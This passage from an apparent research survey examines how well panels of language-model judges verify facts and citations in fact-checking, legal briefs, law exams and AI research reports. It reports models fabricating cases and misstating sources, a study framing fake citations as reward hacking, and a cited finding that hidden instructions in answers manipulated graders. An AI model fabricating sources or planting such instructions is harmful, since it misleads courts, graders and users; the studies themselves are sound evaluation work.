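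Zhou and Lin intended their two measures to show when a panel needs source checks. The checks turn on if, in a sample of labeled claims, the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and chance is unlikely to explain the number of unanimous mistakes. The program then checks every claim the majority accepts, so the measures save lookups only when the checks stay off. That happened consistently only on a set of artificial, self-contradictory claims. On CREAK, a collection of commonsense claims, the checks turned on in eight of ten trials, although the majority accepted only 2.9% of the false claims.

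A decision to leave the checks off can also become wrong when the type of false claim changes. When Zhou and Lin replaced the self-contradictory claims with claims whose numbers had been changed, the unchecked panel's false accepts rose from 1.3% to 42.9%. A designer with the resources for the lookups is probably better off checking every accepted claim from the start.

### Harder claims and worse sources

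A judge can catch an altered date by comparing two short sentences. SciFact, a collection of scientific claims and the paper abstracts that support or contradict them, is closer to real citation checking. One of its false claims is that the protein aPKCz enhances tumors, whereas the evidence shows that losing the protein enhances them.

Without a source, all three judges accepted the same 10 of the 190 false SciFact claims. With the full abstracts, they accepted none unanimously, and the correlation between their false accepts fell from 0.312 to 0.108. With just the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, it fell only to 0.247. The judges therefore still tended to miss the same claims, but each accepted only 2% to 6% of the false claims when it had the abstract. At those rates, we would expect no unanimous mistakes on 190 claims even from independent judges, so we can't infer much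 from their absence about whether the judges' errors are still linked.

Zhou and Lin then replaced the correct abstract with the results of a weak search, which ranked sentences by the words they shared with the claim. For false claims, the top three sentences included any of the marked evidence only 43.7% of the time. When the program used these sentences to check the claims that the majority had accepted, false accepts still fell from 21.1% to 2.1%. But accepted true claims also fell, from 59.5% to 32.6%, or to 29.5% with only the top sentence.

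The judges seem to have rejected claims mainly because the sentences did not confirm them. Even when the search had missed the evidence, they rejected about 95% of the false claims. Balanced accuracy fell from 69% without a source to 65% with the three sentences when they lacked the evidence.

A correct source can also make judges miss a mistake in the claim itself. For the self-contradictory set, Zhou and Lin added an impossible statement, such as two dates in the wrong order, to a true claim. The majority accepted 1.3% of these claims without a reference and 13.8% when the program gave the judges a reference for every claim. The reference supported the original part of the claim but didn't cover the addition, and the judges only had to decide whether the claim was consistent with the reference. Requiring the panel to accept a claim both with and without the source kept false accepts at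 0.9%.

Judges may also share a belief that the source contradicts. When *Judging Against the Reference* replaced the reference answers to science questions with random answers of the same kind, GPT-4o's accuracy at judging answers fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges typically erred by rejecting an answer that matched the replacement. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step made the drop on these questions larger. The replacements were often absurd, so the result may exaggerate the problem. But a panel of older models could make the same mistake when a new study overturns a familiar finding.

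### When the program has to find the evidence

In most of Zhou and Lin's tests, the program already had the right source. A fact-checking program in real use has to search for it, so a wrong verdict can come from the search, the judge or the code that processes the judge's reply. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues measured these steps separately in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). They tested 293 claims, 193 based on Wikipedia and 100 from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. For each claim, their program searched once and gave the judge, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, at most eight passages.

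The test used two sets of evidence. One was small and held only evidence that human annotators had selected. The other was the full collection, with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and a large archive of web pages for the AVeriTeC claims.

In the small store, the program found all the marked evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. It still gave the wrong verdict on 62 of them, and in 56 of those cases the judge had all the evidence. In 33 of the 56, the claim had a definite answer but the final verdict was "not enough information". The judge chose that verdict in 15 of these cases, and in the other 18 the program changed the judge's definite verdict.

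The program made these changes using four rules meant to ensure that evidence supports each verdict. It replaced any verdict that broke a rule with "not enough information". The table covers all 293 claims.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge must mark at least one passage as pointing the same way as its verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
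| For "supported", the judge must report that the evidence covers the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The judge must answer "conflicting" if passages point both ways, and only then | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| If the claim reports what someone said, a second call must confirm who said it and when | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |

The last rule did the most harm, partly because a list of words triggered it. For example, the program reviewed a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb of speaking. The rules together reduced the number of correct verdicts on the AVeriTeC claims from 71 to 65.

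The rules look better if the only aim is to block false claims. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions, and the judge had a passage describing the holiday as honoring them. The judge correctly reasoned that the passage refuted the claim, but its verdict was "supported". The program found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Pavlíček and colleagues count both verdicts as wrong because the right answer was "refuted", but the change prevented a false accept. The same thing happened with four other claims. Changing a correct "refuted" to "not enough information" also keeps a false claim blocked, although the reader loses the explanation.

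Judges given the same passages also tended to withhold a verdict on the same claims. Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten judges from eight model families. On 26 of the 215 claims with a definite answer, at least seven of the ten judges ended with "not enough information". If the judges had done this independently at their average rate, the expected number of such claims would have been less than one. The researchers did not confirm that the passages were sufficient to decide these claims, so some of the refusals may have been justified. Still, giving judges the source does not make them independent. It may replace some shared false accepts with shared refusals, which are safer but can block true claims.

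With the full collection, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on a harder set of Wikipedia claims, and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. For wrong verdicts on claims that had marked evidence, the next table shows how far that evidence had reached.

| Where the marked evidence was | Errors with the small store | Errors with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
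| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not among the passages sent to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| In front of the judge | 56 | 20 |
| The program failed to complete the task | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable. For AVeriTeC, the small store held annotators' written answers, while the full collection held whole web pages, and a page can reach the judge without its relevant passage. Missing evidence also isn't always the cause of an error. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) notes that annotators usually mark enough evidence to settle a claim, not every sentence that could settle it.

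Almost all the loss on the Wikipedia claims came from the 65 whose correct label was "not enough information". The program got 49 of these right with the small store but only 14 with the full collection. The small store often had nothing on the subject, so the judge had little to misread. When the full collection supplied pages on the subject, the judge usually gave a definite verdict. PARCEL's judges had similar trouble with claims that the source didn't address, although nobody checked whether the extra evidence justified some of the program's definite verdicts.

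More searching did not help much. Pavlíček and colleagues also tried an agent that chose its own searches and used almost nine model calls per claim. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it was right 54.2% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a single search. The agent gave the judge all the marked evidence for 233 of the 488 claims that had any, while the single search did so for 309. A simpler design, in which the model could ask for a missing fact, gained one to four points in one run but more than doubled the number of model calls. That gain is uncertain, because repeating the single search with practically identical inputs changed 32 of 293 verdicts.

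### Another judge or a better source?

Zhou and Lin's SciFact results allow a direct comparison between using larger judges and providing a source. The judges in their second panel had 27 to 72 billion parameters, compared with 7 to 12 billion in the small panel. In the rows with a source, the program checked only the claims that the majority had accepted from memory.

| Panel | Source | False claims accepted (of 190) | True claims accepted (of 190) | Balanced accuracy |
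|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 40 | 113 | 69.2% |
| Larger | None | 44 | 139 | 75.0% |
| Small | Three sentences from a weak search | 4 | 62 | 65.3% |
| Small | Full abstract | 3 | 96 | 74.5% |
| Larger | Full abstract | 2 | 121 | 81.3% |

Larger judges and a good source improve balanced accuracy by about the same amount, but they reduce different errors. The larger judges accepted more true claims but no fewer false ones, while the abstracts prevented more than 90% of the false accepts. Without a source, the larger panel unanimously accepted 21 false claims, about twice as many as the small panel. For a user who mainly wants to stop false claims, providing the source is therefore a better first step than using larger judges. Adding more judges without a source is likely to help even less, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

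The models in these panels are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which recall more facts. Without a source, GPT-4o still missed 86 of the 300 changed numbers but only 14 of the 300 changed names. Stronger judges may therefore need a source less often for well-known names than for exact figures and dates.

Pavlíček's small-store results suggest that, once the judge reliably receives the right passage, it is better to work on improving the judge and the program that handles its replies rather than retrieval. A citation checker may reach that point sooner than a general fact-checker, because the citation names the document. It still has to find the relevant passage, and in the full collection most errors occurred when the needed evidence had not reached the judge. Saving the passages the judge received along with each verdict lets a designer see whether retrieval or a later step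 needs fixing.

In Zhou and Lin's tests, the judges cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, so nearly all the expense came from obtaining sources. Half of their claims were false, and the program had to obtain between two and three sources for each changed number it stopped and about six for each changed name. If only one claim in ten were false and the judges' error rates stayed the same, it would need about 13 sources for each changed number and 49 for each changed name. That could be too expensive for a large archive, but a lawyer filing a brief with 40 citations should have the sources anyway. If a source is unavailable, such as an opinion missing from a legal database, the program should mark the claim as unchecked, because extra judges would only add more verdicts from memory.

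## Where do these checks fail in law?

Invented cases reach the courts even though a legal citation should be one of the easier things to check. It names a public document and usually a page, and the opposing lawyers have good reason to look it up. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in Manhattan, sanctioned two lawyers over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a public database in which Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has recorded more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving material that AI fabricated. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

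It is unclear whether the problem is still growing. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin has seen fewer cases in 2026 and credits greater awareness and better models. But *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study from June 2026, found that filings with invented citations were still increasing.

On November 20, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit posted a rule that, as Henderson reports it, requires lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, dismissing the appeal or ordering the filer to pay some of the opponent's legal fees. Even if a panel of language models accepts every citation, a person must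 still check them all to satisfy the rule. The panel is useful only if it finds errors that this person would have missed.

### Five kinds of planted error

*Who Checks the Citations?* introduces LePhantomCite, a test of whether language models can find bad citations in legal briefs. The Princeton researchers took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In half of the excerpts, they planted errors modeled on mistakes in real filings. They also added 300 statements, written by language models, of what a case had decided. They checked these by hand against Westlaw, a paid legal database, and found that only 42 were right. The finished set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

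| Error | How the researchers made it | Share GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Changed the volume, series or page to an implausible value | Over 80% |
| Wrong name | Combined the name of one real case with the reference of another | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Changed the cited page, for example from 514 to 511 | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
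| Misrepresentation | Changed the meaning of the stated holding, or used a false one written by a model | 83.2% |

Five models worked as agents, each choosing its own next step, such as searching a legal database, reading an opinion or searching the web. Each had up to 30 steps per excerpt and kept a written record of what it had and hadn't verified. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8 with web search and access to CourtListener, the free database of court opinions.

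On the 390 test excerpts, GPT-5 had the highest recall, catching 84.4% of the errors, but its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was only 40.8%. Claude Code had a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%. These figures imply that for every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 would catch about 84 and raise about 122 false flags, while Claude Code would catch about 63 and raise about 20 false flags.

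| | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | 20 |

Someone who switched from Claude Code to GPT-5 would catch about 22 more errors but get about 103 more false alarms, nearly five for each extra error caught. The two systems differ in both the model and the software around it, so the results don't show which difference made GPT-5 flag so many more citations. Opus 4.8 appears to be the newest model with published results on this test, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better.

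A few of the findings scored as false alarms were probably correct. The agents found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers had made, but only the planted errors counted in the scoring.

Without search tools, GPT-5 caught only 58.2% of the errors. The tools raised the catch rate of all five models but lowered the precision of three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, caught 66.9% of errors with the tools, up from 43.5%, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 25.3% to 16.9%. More searching also produces more empty results, and a weak model may treat each one as evidence of a fake.

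GPT-5 often missed errors because it ran out of steps or behaved unreliably. Unreliable behavior, such as replying in the wrong format, stopping early or overlooking part of the text about a citation, caused 30.6% of the misses that the researchers examined. Longer documents would make these problems worse. The test excerpts contain a median of two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000. At the rate GPT-5 worked in the test, it would need well over 4,000 steps to check a brief that long.

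GPT-5 missed 47% of the wrong pages but only 17% of the misrepresentations, although the paper's conclusion describes misrepresentation as the hardest error to detect. The 17% figure may overstate GPT-5's ability to detect misrepresentations, because 86% of the 300 model-written statements were false. A judge that flagged all of them without reading any would have scored very well on that part of the test.

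### Missing pages and missing cases

Wrong page numbers are hard to catch largely because the correct ones are often unavailable. US court opinions are in the public domain, but the page numbers that lawyers cite come from commercial publishers' editions, and for many cases only Westlaw and LexisNexis provide them. A language-model judge can't confirm that a sentence is on page 514 if its copy of the opinion has no page numbers, whatever its instructions. A subscription would provide them, but *Who Checks the Citations?* reports that commercial providers routinely charge up to $100 for a query, which many people who represent themselves can't afford.

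Sometimes the whole case is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations that CourtListener lacked, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%.

Adding judges does not reduce this error if they all search the same database, and adding a second database would help more. Suppose three judges each treat "not found" as "fake". They will all reject a real case that the database lacks, and the panel will flag it under either a majority or a veto rule. Their agreement would look like strong evidence, although it comes from the same gap in the database.

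The problem may grow as models cite more obscure cases. The Princeton researchers gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases. The median case it cited had over 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Less famous cases are more likely to be missing from a free database, and the newer models produced more citations per document.

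In Canada the same checker would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, because a nonprofit there runs CanLII, a free database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. An Ontario tribunal remarked that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but no US court could assume that a simple search would be enough.

A database can also leave out one level of government's statutes. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, collected 81 practice cases for the German state exam in public law, each with a model solution. German public law includes both federal and state statutes, and 38.7% of the provisions in the model solutions are state law. A collection of federal statutes contained only 54.2% of the cited provisions, so a panel with only that collection would find no record of about 46% of them, even though they are correctly cited. Adding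 the statutes of Bavaria, where the cases come from, raised coverage to 91.3%.

### When most of the flags are wrong

False alarms matter more when false citations are rare. Suppose a checker reviews 10,000 citations, of which 100 (1%) are false. If it catches 85% of the false ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, it raises 85 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of its flags are right.

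In general, if *p* is the share of citations that are false, *d* the share of false citations that the checker catches and *f* the share of good citations that it flags, then

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The table keeps the same checker and changes only how common false citations are.

| False citations | Caught | Good citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
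|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85 of 100 | 495 | 15% |
| 6.57% | 558 of 657 | 467 | 54% |
| 25% | 2,125 of 2,500 | 375 | 85% |

The middle row uses the rate at which GPT-5.1 invented citations in the Princeton experiment, which was well below GPT-3.5's rate of about 25% but above the 1.23% of the best GPT-4o version. The researchers counted only nonexistent cases and names that didn't match the reference, so the true error rate of such drafts is higher. The last row is close to the mix of good and bad citations in LePhantomCite. A checker that looks reliable when a quarter of the citations are bad can therefore be wrong about most of the citations it flags in carefully prepared briefs.

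We estimate that in the Princeton test, Claude Code raised roughly 6 false alarms for every 100 good citations and GPT-5 raised roughly 40, assuming the test excerpts have the same mix of citations as the full set. If 1% of citations were false, only about 9% of Claude Code's flags and 2% of GPT-5's would be right.

Some users can tolerate a low share of correct flags. In a brief with 40 citations, the checker in the example would flag two or three, which a lawyer could look up quickly. But a court that treated each flag as proof of a fabricated case would be wrong about six times in seven.

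Requiring two checkers to agree before flagging a citation could help a great deal, but only if they make different mistakes. If the two checkers in the example make independent errors, they jointly flag 72 of the 100 false citations and only about 25 of the good ones, so 74% of the flags are right. But if four fifths of each checker's false alarms are real cases missing from a database they share, they jointly flag about 397 good citations. Only 15% of the flags are then right, the same as with one checker, and 13 more false citations are missed.

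### What a lookup cannot settle

Free Law Project, which runs CourtListener, offers several free ways to check whether a case exists. If someone pastes a paragraph into its Citation Lookup page, the page looks up only the first citation. Developers can check a full brief with the interface introduced in 2024. A newer connector lets AI assistants search CourtListener directly, but they don't always use it correctly. In the Princeton test, 21.5% of Claude Code's requests to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed the names of the search tools instead of first looking up which ones were available.

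Hicks, who writes for Free Law Project, says these tools do not check whether a case supports the point it is cited for. For example, in *Jakes v. Youngblood*, a 2025 case in a Pennsylvania federal court, the defendant's lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. *Blackwell* is a real 2007 decision of the Pennsylvania Superior Court, and the name, volume and page in the filing lead to it. But according to *Who Checks the Citations?*, the opinion contains nothing about identifying a speaker's defamatory words in a complaint. Any number of language-model judges would pass this citation if they only looked it up.

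A language-model judge that reads the opinion could catch that error, but the opinion won't show whether the case is still good law. Lawyers check that with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. The established citators require a subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped label. Hicks also describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that relied on decisions courts had set aside.

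*L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) gives an example of a model's memory failing on a legal question. When asked about the current status of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, the model answered that it was still in effect, although President Trump had revoked it on January 20, 2025. Telling the model to reason step by step did not help, because it inferred from the fact that executive orders do not expire automatically that this one still applied. When the system searched the web, it found the revocation and answered correctly.

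A panel of models whose training data ended before the revocation could easily make the same mistake unanimously. Giving them the text of the order would not help, because the text is genuine and supports the claim. They need a source newer than the one cited.

A lookup also can't distinguish a majority opinion from a dissent. Even PARCEL's language-model judges, which had the whole text, got only 86% of swaps between the two right on average. A program could help by labeling each part of the document before a model reads it, if the database keeps the parts separate.

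Jurisdiction raises a similar difficulty because a case can be real, current and accurately quoted but come from a court whose decisions don't bind the one hearing the dispute. A model judge that receives only a paragraph and the cited opinion may not have the name of the court hearing the dispute, so the program has to supply it. Tests of this are also limited. LePhantomCite uses federal briefs, and Hicks points out that most tests of legal AI rely on federal records because a single system collects them, although state courts receive the vast majority of US cases.

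### Two models and a person read the same claims

Yuan and Wang's test of their L-MARS system also compares model verdicts with a human's. L-MARS answers legal questions by searching, asking a judge model whether the results are sufficient, searching again if they aren't, and then writing an answer with citations. They ran it on 100 multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam, with GPT-5.4 mini writing the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each claim in the answers with its cited source.

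| | Questions right | Claims that the source supports | Claims that the source doesn't support | Claims with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 71% | 10.9% | 51.4% | 34.3% |
| Repeated search with a judge | 76% | 23.7% | 54.1% | 13.2% |
| Repair of dead links added | 69% | 23.4% | 36.5% | 36.6% |

The remaining claims had partial support or a broken link. The judge that controlled the search more than doubled the share of supported claims, but still left fewer than a quarter fully supported by their source. The answers were right far more often than their citations, so testing only whether the system chose the correct option would have missed the citation problems.

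The last row shows how a check can appear to work. After writing an answer, the system looked for a replacement whenever a cited page would not open. This reduced dead links from 2.4% of claims to 0.9%. But when the system found no replacement, it removed the citation and left the claim in the answer, and the share of claims without a citation almost tripled.

To test how reliable Gemini's verdicts were, Yuan and Wang had one person label 65 of the claims without seeing what Gemini had decided. Agreement between the two, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.458, below the minimum of 0.55 they had set in advance. Much of the disagreement was about which web pages would open. The person could not open 15 of the 20 pages that Gemini had reached, and Gemini had reported 10 of the 15 pages that the person reached as unreachable. On the 35 claims for which neither reported a dead link, kappa was 0.518,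 still below the minimum.

Two models agreed more closely. When Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled 57 claims that Gemini had already judged, the kappa on the same supported-or-not question was 0.661. The gap between 0.661 and 0.518 may be partly chance, because the samples are small and contain different claims, and the human verdicts came from one person, helped by another Claude model that picked out relevant passages. Still, measuring only the agreement between Gemini and Haiku would have made the verdicts look more dependable than the human comparison suggests.

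The citations in this test were mostly to web pages, because the researchers switched off the search for court cases. References to printed law reports don't stop working the way web links do. When a brief cites a web page, the checker should save a copy, so that anyone who later disputes the verdict can read the text the language model was given.

### Judges that grade law exams

Law exams test whether a language-model judge can recognize sound legal reasoning, which is harder than checking citations. But they make this easier than it would be in practice, because the judge usually receives a reference solution and a lawyer checking a brief doesn't have one.

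In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three language models (GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik) on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but each also had to write a judgment in a sample case. The official examining committee gave these judgments 8 to 37 points out of 100 and failed all three for cardinal errors, which are serious enough to fail an answer by themselves. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, reports that a model judge given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points.

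Three judgments are a very small sample, and the models are all old now. Still, a gap of at least 48 points between the examiners and a model judge that was given the right answer is hard to dismiss. The scoring may be one reason for the gap. If a judge adds up points for structure, facts, citations and reasoning, an answer can lose a few points for a fatal mistake and keep the rest, much as a majority of specialists can outvote the one that found the error. Nagl recommends defining cardinal errors in advance, with a set deduction or a lower grade for each. This would work like a veto, but nobody has tested whether it would have caught the errors in the Polish judgments.

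*GradeLegal* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested language models, including panels of them, on grading German law exams. In the study, 27 models graded 71 student answers to a criminal law case and 16 to a public law case, on the German scale from 0 to 18. The study measured agreement with the human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which squares the distance between two grades, so a difference of four points counts 16 times as much as a difference of one.

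GPT-5's agreement with human graders depended heavily on the material in the prompt. In public law, it scored 0.576 with only the case and the student's answer, 0.793 with a model solution added, 0.846 with a rubric (a list of which points earn which marks) instead, and 0.911 with both. The last figure equals the highest agreement between human graders. In criminal law, where the answers were about four times as long, GPT-5 scored only 0.599 with all of this material, and 58% of its grades were at least two points off, on a scale where four points is a pass.

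The researchers also combined three large open models (Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B) into a panel and took the median of their grades. The table compares the panel with whichever member did best with the same material.

| Material in the prompt | Criminal law: best member | Criminal law: panel | Public law: best member | Public law: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case and answer only | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.501 | 0.144 |
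| Model solution | 0.283 | 0.267 | 0.600 | 0.494 |
| Rubric | 0.305 | 0.324 | 0.709 | 0.740 |
| Model solution and rubric | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.790 | 0.881 |

With the rubric, the panel beat its best member in both subjects, but without it the panel did worse than its best member in both. Without any guidance in public law, DeepSeek alone scored 0.501, but the other two members were barely better than chance and pulled the median down to 0.144. A rubric seems to make all three judges good enough for their separate errors to cancel out. The exact gains are uncertain because there were only 16 public law answers. The panel never matched GPT-5 with the full material.

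The largest gain, 0.15, came from three smaller models in criminal law when the researchers took the lowest of the three grades instead of the median, so that one harsh grade decided the result. This probably worked because these models tend to grade generously, but it also raised the share of answers that the panel marked too low. The researchers tried both rules on the same answers, so a user could not have known beforehand which would do better.

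A newer model is not always a safer choice. In public law, GPT-5.1 scored 0.596 when it had only the case and the answer, slightly higher than GPT-5, but its score fell to 0.361 when it also had the rubric and the model solution. Someone who replaced a tested judge with its successor could have made the panel worse without noticing.

Grading against a model solution is a problem in law because legal questions often have more than one defensible answer. German law forbids examiners to mark a well-argued, defensible solution as wrong merely because it differs from the model solution. Nagl found no study that had tested whether language-model judges follow this rule. The closest evidence is a study of Thai bar exam answers in which three examiners disagreed about how to grade points the regulations didn't cover. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the examiners' majority,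 and none reproduced the defensible minority view. A panel of such judges would agree strongly and could still reject a sound argument that most lawyers don't favor.

Language-model judges do better when lawyers turn the task into specific yes-or-no questions. In a test of legal research that Nagl reviews, judges from three companies applied criteria that attorneys had written for each question. Their kappa with the majority of three attorneys was 0.71 to 0.73, while the attorneys' kappa with one another was 0.64. This comparison favors the model judges somewhat, since a majority of three people is a steadier standard than any one of them. The result is still the best for model judges in this group of studies, and it depended on experts deciding in advance what to check.

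People who file legal documents also have a motive to manipulate the checks, because they want to win. Nagl cites a study in which instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attempts on average. A court that screened filings with a panel of language models would have to expect such hidden text, and every model that read the filing would be exposed to it.

In *GPBAM*, Zubaer and colleagues used a panel of three judges from different developers to grade 2,592 essays that 32 models had written about the 81 Bavarian cases. The judges had the model solution for each case. They ranked the 32 models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95, but agreed less closely on individual essays, at 0.78 to 0.81. The panel also passed a basic test of its scale by giving 100 points to every model solution and 0 to solutions of the wrong case.

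The researchers then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, grade 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the panel had, but its scores rose only 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the panel's. The two nearly agreed on the weakest essays, and the gap between them widened as the panel's scores rose. Opus 5's written comments showed that it objected more to invented legal provisions and to conclusions that reversed the correct result, which are errors a citation checker needs to catch. The three judges had apparently been lenient about the same things, which could not be detected from their high agreement. No human has graded these essays, so Opus 5 may have been too strict.

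## Where do these checks fail in medicine, science and research reports?

A legal citation usually leads to a fixed public text, but sources in other fields are harder to check. AI-written research reports mostly cite web pages, which can change or disappear. Scholarly references lead to thousands of journals, many behind paywalls. A chatbot's medical advice may cite nothing, so a judge has to compare it with medical knowledge in general, which doctors don't always agree on.

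The errors these checks miss also vary by type of text. Research reports often cite a real page but misstate what it contains. Fabricated references can pass a database lookup, and medical errors can go uncounted because the people who wrote the answer key missed them too.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with links as citations. A program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its link. If a link came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to the preceding sentences that had no link. Each pair then went through three checks:

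1. **Link Works.** A program opens the address. The link fails if the page is gone, blocks access or takes too long to load.
2. **Relevant Content.** A judge reads up to 5,000 characters of the page and decides whether it covers the same topic as the sentence.
3. **Fact Check.** A judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The sentence fails if the page contradicts them, doesn't mention them or leaves the judge uncertain.

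The table shows five of the 11 commercial models.

| Model | Links that work | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 scored above 94% for links and above 80% for relevance, but only 39% to 77% for facts. A reader who clicked a few links to see whether the sources looked right would find almost nothing wrong.

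The models' factual claims became less reliable when the models did more research. When Onweller and colleagues limited them to two tool calls, such as web searches, the cited pages supported 78.6% of GPT-5.4's sentences and 80.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150 calls, those figures fell to 16.7% and 57.9%, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. Longer research might also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

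These scores depend on a single judge, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. If the judge was too strict, the reports' scores are too low.

### Eight judges on one report

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, from the same group at the accounting firm PwC, suggests that strict judges are common. The researchers generated one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and altered about 60% of its cited claims, for example by changing a date or swapping cause and effect. Six models then proposed one label for relevance and one for factual support for each of the 624 pairs of claims and citations. A human reviewer checked all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

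The table lists the eight judges by price because most of their makers don't publish model sizes. It shows each judge's agreement with the final labels, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Relative price | Relevance | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.461 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
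| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.343 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.463 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.322 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.551 | 0.701 |

More expensive judges were not reliably better. GPT-5-mini was clearly better on relevance than Sonnet, which costs about 14 times as much. On factual support, the differences between judges were too small to rank them. GPT-5-mini scored highest on relevance and Opus on support, but both were among the six models that proposed the labels, which may have helped them. On the disputed pairs, which the human settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, but GPT-5.4-mini led on support.

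The judges caught most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest changes to nearly all of the reversed statements. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. All eight accepted fewer pages as relevant than were labeled relevant. On factual support, we can calculate the errors of two judges from the published scores.

| | Unsupported claims accepted (of 509) | Supported claims rejected (of 115) |
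|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71 (14%) | 21 (18%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12 (2%) | 54 (47%) |

These two judges have almost the same kappa, but one accepts six times as many unsupported claims as the other, GPT-OSS-120B, which rejects nearly half of the supported ones. If GPT-OSS-120B judged a report whose citations were all correct, the report would score about 53%. So we can't read the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues found directly as the share of accurate citations.

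The labels may be too strict. The researchers left about 40% of the claims unaltered, but only 18.4% of the pairs were labeled as supported, so roughly half or more of the unaltered claims must not have been labeled as supported. The model that wrote the original report may have cited badly, or the six labeling models may all have been too strict. The reviewer confirmed all 870 of the labeling models' unanimous decisions, but a shared mistake is hard to notice when six verdicts agree.

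### Fabricated references that pass the lookup

The opposite problem appeared in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a study by Zain Naboulsi, who registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Twelve openly available models answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine and gave 40,840 citations. An automated lookup found 8,860 and marked the other 31,980 as fabricated or unverifiable.

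The lookup alone was unreliable, so Naboulsi added a second stage in which a judge with web search re-examined all 31,980 flagged citations. On a sample of 50 citations that he labeled blind, this raised agreement with his labels from 46% to 96%.

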